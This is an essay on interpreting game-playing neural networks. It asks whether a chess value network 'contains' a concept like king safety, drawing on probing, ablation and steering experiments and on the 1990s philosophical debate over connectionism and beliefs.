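*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes experiments that provide a precedent for the constant-effect test. Researchers studied a network that moves through mazes in search of cheese, and calculated how the cheese changed its activations in one maze. Subtracting this difference made the network ignore the cheese, even in a different maze with the cheese in the same place, so the effect seemed to depend on the cheese's position rather than the layout of the walls. A second change, which drew the network towards the top-right corner, often transferred between mazes too. These experiments show the same kind of effect in different settings, but the constant-effect test also requires the effect to be the same size. They also concern the choice of moves rather than a value.

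Zhou and colleagues still provide the most direct measurements of joint effects on a value, which they made by removing sets of stones from KataGo's input. They measured interactions between stones rather than between larger terms.

Sandmann and colleagues changed two internal parts of a chess network at once, though neither part was an engine term. In Lc0's network, attention heads pass information between squares. One connection carries information about the player's second move in a puzzle back to the square where the first move lands. Sandmann and colleagues tested it in 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer:

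| Connections cut | Correct move no longer first | Log-odds of correct move fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The main connection | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| The main connection and a similar one in the next layer | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Two other connections, as a control | 7.5% | 1.7% |

They conclude that the second connection partly backs up the first. This would produce a joint effect, because cutting either connection alone does little damage if the other can still carry the information. Calculating the size of that effect would also require the average change in log-odds after cutting each connection alone and after cutting both.

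Redundancy could also make a term look unused when the network does use it. If a value network carried king safety along two paths and either was enough, changing one might barely affect the evaluation. An intervention with little effect is therefore better evidence that the network ignores a term if the researcher has changed every part of the layer from which a probe can recover that term.

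## What it takes for a network to contain a concept

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a value network and still disagree about whether it contains king safety. Suppose a linear probe predicts the king safety term with an r² of 0.8, no single unit holds the term, and changing the activations along one direction shifts both the evaluation and the reading for mobility. A researcher who probes for one term at a time may consider the r² sufficient. One who thinks the network's features differ from the engine's terms may insist on a separate variable with the same definition. A researcher who splits the value into interactions between pieces can describe the output without deciding whether the network contains king safety. Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1990s about whether a neural network can contain beliefs.

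### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to classify sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units, one output unit, and a total of 73 weights and biases. They trained it until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in the training set.

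They compared this network with the everyday idea of a belief as a separate state with a content, which can cause an action or another belief while other beliefs stay idle. Someone can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

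According to Ramsey and colleagues, the same question makes no sense for their network, because each weight contributes to the answers for many sentences and each answer depends on many weights. They trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and the added sentence did not appear as a separate part of the network. Many weights differed between the two networks, and the differences didn't match up with individual sentences.

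Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents an individual sentence.
2. Therefore the representation of one sentence can't play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Everyday psychology holds that individual beliefs do play such roles.
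4. Therefore, if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs do not exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They took no position on whether memory does work this way.

The argument can be adapted to evaluation terms such as king safety. If a network must have a separate part that acts on its own to contain king safety, then a value network in which every activation contributes to many terms doesn't contain it, no matter how accurately a probe predicts king safety from those activations.

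One objection that Ramsey and colleagues made to their critics doesn't apply to a king safety score, however. Some critics proposed that the network's belief is the pattern of its four hidden activations, which for "Dogs have fur" is 21, 75, 73 and 12. The objection was that a belief can last for years, while an activation pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the sentence. A position's king safety score only has to exist while the network is processing that position, so the activations could hold the score, and the weights would store the method for calculating it.

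### Separate parts in shared units

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network like theirs might store each sentence separately in some hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

In the layer described earlier, one unit holds p + q and the other holds p − q. A researcher can raise p by 1 without changing q by adding 1 to both units. If the next layer uses only p, which is half the sum of the two units, q has no effect, even though both units that carry it are active and in use.

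Forster and Saidel replied along these lines in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if some units and connections are causally active in encoding one representation, every other representation they encode must be active too. As a counterexample, they offered a network that Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

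A defender of the argument can answer that whatever acts separately in such a network isn't truly distributed. In the two-unit layer, p has its own direction, and a change of coordinates would give it its own unit. Whether the layer has a separate part for p therefore depends on whether directions count as parts or only units do. Researchers who use linear probes already treat directions as parts. By that standard, Othello-GPT has separate parts for the squares of its board. Nanda and colleagues could turn over one disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations, and the predicted moves changed to match.

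A network can also encode a concept without using the same pattern each time. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the variables in connectionist networks stand for features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. In a standard example from the debate, a network that represents scenes involving coffee has no single pattern for coffee, because every pattern that includes coffee also includes features of the scene.

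King safety could be encoded this way, with one direction while the queens are on the board and another after they come off. A single linear probe would then fit a compromise between the two. A researcher could train one probe on positions with queens and another on positions without them, then test each on the other's positions. If neither transfers, the network may have two context-dependent patterns instead of one variable. Poor transfer could also come from the probes themselves, as with the chess transformer tested on Chess960, so the researcher would need to check whether editing each direction works only in its own context.

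Egan rejects a different step in the argument, the claim that a representation needs a separate part to be a cause. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the gene's complex chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, king safety could be a scattered combination of activations that looks arbitrary unit by unit and still affects the evaluation. Her point is convincing, but it gives a researcher no way to decide which combinations to accept. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a reason to exclude some combinations, but the restriction needn't require a term to have its own unit.

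### Clouseau's two reasons

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief causes an action, which Stich describes in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Under this test, a belief causes an action if the agent would not have acted without it. The test doesn't require finding the belief inside the network. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

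Many interventions on networks rely on the same reasoning. Stich objected that the test fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion through his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part.

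Value networks can have the same problem. Suppose that one path carries the danger to White's king, a backup path supplies whatever the first one fails to carry, and the value falls by the total. If the danger is 4, three runs of the network give:

| Run | First path | Backup path | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| First path removed | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| First path removed, backup held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

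The second run suggests that the first path is irrelevant. The third run shows that this path produced the original value, because the backup stays as inactive as it was in the normal run. Nobody can hold one of Clouseau's beliefs fixed like this, but researchers routinely do it with parts of a network. Stich's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on removing one thing at a time, but it doesn't prevent researchers from finding out what caused an output. Sandmann and colleagues found partial backup between two connections in Lc0's network, which suggests that the precaution matters in practice.

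Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the many different networks that can store "Dogs have fur" would have nothing in common that a scientist could describe in terms of units and weights. If they are right, the networks that contain king safety might be unrelated cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports evidence against this. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task, if the patterns are compared with a suitable measure. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second training run of AlphaZero and found that concepts developed very consistently. Both runs used the same training method, so the result doesn't show that a differently designed engine would have the same concepts.

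Experiments can test only part of the original argument. A probe can find a candidate for a separate part of the network, and an edit can show whether it is separate and whether it has an effect. No experiment can test the premise about what everyday psychology means by a belief, or its chess counterpart, the premise that a network contains a term only if it has a separate part for that term.

### Harding's criteria in a game network

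In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes two of them: the activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives the third, that it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

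The information criterion is the easiest to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a long philosophical tradition in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. By that standard, even the raw board carries information about king safety. To make the criterion harder to meet, a researcher has to specify which probes are allowed and what the activations must add beyond the raw board.

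*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what a layer's activations contribute beyond a baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a linear probe for king safety gets an r² of 0.30 from the raw board, 0.30 from a layer's activations, and 0.55 from both together. The layer then makes something available that a linear probe can't get from the board, which comparing the first two scores would miss. For example, the layer may have made attacks on the king easier to read while discarding the positions of the pawns in front of the king.

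The use criterion requires an intervention, and a change in the output isn't enough. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, it is evidence of use if a model's behaviour gets worse as its representation becomes less accurate. In a value network, a researcher could make the king safety reading wrong by different amounts and measure how much accuracy the evaluation loses. A random disturbance also makes evaluations less accurate, so the researcher should also check that the errors go in the predicted direction. If the edit makes White's king seem safer than it is, the network should overrate White.

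Harding defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should avoid this, but a task-relative definition is helpful for networks such as AlphaZero's, which have separate outputs for moves and value. A king safety reading could affect the choice of moves but not the value, and reporting that "the network uses king safety" would hide the difference.

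To test for misrepresentation, a researcher needs to know the truth independently of the network. This is simple for material, because anyone can count the pieces. If the activations indicated a rook that wasn't on the board, and the evaluation rose accordingly, the network would be misrepresenting material. King safety has no agreed answer, so when a probe's reading differs from Stockfish's score, the error could be in the network, the probe or Stockfish's formula. The same uncertainty applies to the total score in the 12 positions where White could capture a queen. A deep search could settle some of these cases by finding a forced mate or refuting an attack.

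Philosophers disagree about whether the last criterion is necessary. Harding includes it on the grounds that a representation should help explain success and a misrepresentation should help explain failure. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Even if it isn't part of the definition, the criterion is useful in practice in chess. If a researcher finds a misjudged attack and correcting the king safety reading improves the evaluation, that is evidence that the reading caused the mistake.

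### Four claims about one term

"The network contains king safety" can mean at least four things, which generally take more evidence to establish as one goes down the table:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction: a probe can predict the engine's score from the activations. | The probe does better than probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. |
| Tracking: the network follows the same feature of the board under its own definition. | A reading from the activations follows the feature even where the engine's formula gets it wrong. |
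| Effect: the tracked feature affects the value. | Editing the reading changes the value as a real change in the feature would. |
| Separateness: the feature has this effect as a separate part. | The edit works in many positions and leaves the readings for other terms alone. |

The order isn't strict. A network can track a concept even when the engine's score for it is hard to predict, if the network's version of the concept differs enough from the engine's. Even if a separate part of the network handles the concept, its effect doesn't necessarily add to those of the other parts.

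The evidence is strongest for material. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* found material the easiest term to decode from NNUE, which supports prediction. Tracking is easy to satisfy because piece counts are weighted sums of the network's inputs. Stockfish's derived piece values are evidence of an effect, but removing a queen also removes its mobility and attacks, so these values show that the piece affects the evaluation, not that a material total does. NNUE's additive path is the best candidate for a separate part, but it isn't limited to material and the other layers may also contribute to a piece's value, so separateness remains unproven.

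The evidence is weaker for king safety. Probes on NNUE recovered Stockfish's king-safety score poorly, so even prediction has little support in that network. Pálsson and Björnsson give examples where NNUE evaluates mating attacks better than the handcrafted evaluation does, but these are only a first sign of tracking. The weight that McGrath and colleagues fitted to king safety shows that Stockfish's score tends to go with AlphaZero's value, but not that king safety affects that value. The steering experiment on Lc0 gave only weak evidence that the player's own king safety has a separate influence, and it tested the choice of moves rather than the value. It remains open whether king safety affects the value and whether it has a separate part in it.

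The evidence on imbalance differs between the engine's formula and the facts behind it. McGrath and colleagues' probes recovered Stockfish's imbalance score only weakly from AlphaZero, so prediction has little support. But the bishop pair, which receives the best-known bonus in the formula, could be decoded from Stockfish 15.1's network. This is evidence that the network tracks the bishop pair, and Pálsson and Björnsson's retraining experiment is indirect evidence that the bishop pair affects the value. Because these results come from different networks, they don't show that any one network tracks the bishop pair without encoding the formula.

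### If "contains" is a matter of degree or purpose

A sceptic may object that none of this can settle whether a network contains king safety, because the answer depends on where one draws the line. Stich came to a similar view about beliefs. In his reply to Clark, he points out that getting from "everyday psychology is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to something that fits nearly everything a theory claims about it, a few mistakes in everyday psychology would mean that there are no beliefs. If a word can refer to something that people have largely misdescribed, as the philosopher William Lycan held, it is hard to see how anyone could show that beliefs don't exist. On that view, even "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen. Stich concluded that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases and that the question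 of whether beliefs exist very likely has no definite answer.

Suppose NNUE has its own measure of danger to the king, which agrees with Stockfish's handcrafted formula in most positions and is better in the rest. One can say that NNUE lacks king safety, or that it has king safety and the formula describes it badly. The choice between these descriptions can depend on the purpose of the research. A program that explains positions to players needs a quantity they would recognize as king safety, while an engineer correcting misjudged attacks needs something that can be changed without disrupting the rest of the evaluation.

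Even so, the findings are not a matter of opinion. Once a researcher has specified the layer, the kind of probe, the baseline and the positions, measurement determines the r², how much an edit changes the value, and how far the edit disturbs the readings for other terms. The researcher's purpose determines which of these numbers matter, but it doesn't change whether an edit has an effect.

Both sides of a disagreement can also check whether it is only about the word "contains". Before running an experiment, they can each predict how the value will change when someone edits the king safety reading in a new set of positions. They disagree about the network if their predictions differ, and only about how to use the word if they make the same predictions for this and every other experiment they can think of.

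### How to word a finding

The results in the examples below are invented, except in the one on the bishop pair. The accurate versions are longer mainly because they specify what the researcher measured and where.

| Finding | Wording that claims too much | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe for king safety has an r² of 0.60 at block 10. | The network understands king safety. | A weighted sum of the activations at block 10 accounts for 60% of the variance in Stockfish 8's king safety score. |
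| Linear probes for king safety fail in every layer. | The network has no concept of king safety. | Linear probes did not recover Stockfish 8's king safety score from any layer. |
| Editing one direction lowers White's value by 0.1 on average. | The network adds king safety to its evaluation. | Moving the activations along this direction lowered White's value by an average of 0.1 in the test positions. |
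| A network trained without bishop pair advantages loses about 22 Elo points. | The original network has a separate term for the bishop pair. | Withholding these positions from training made the network weaker by about 22 Elo points. |
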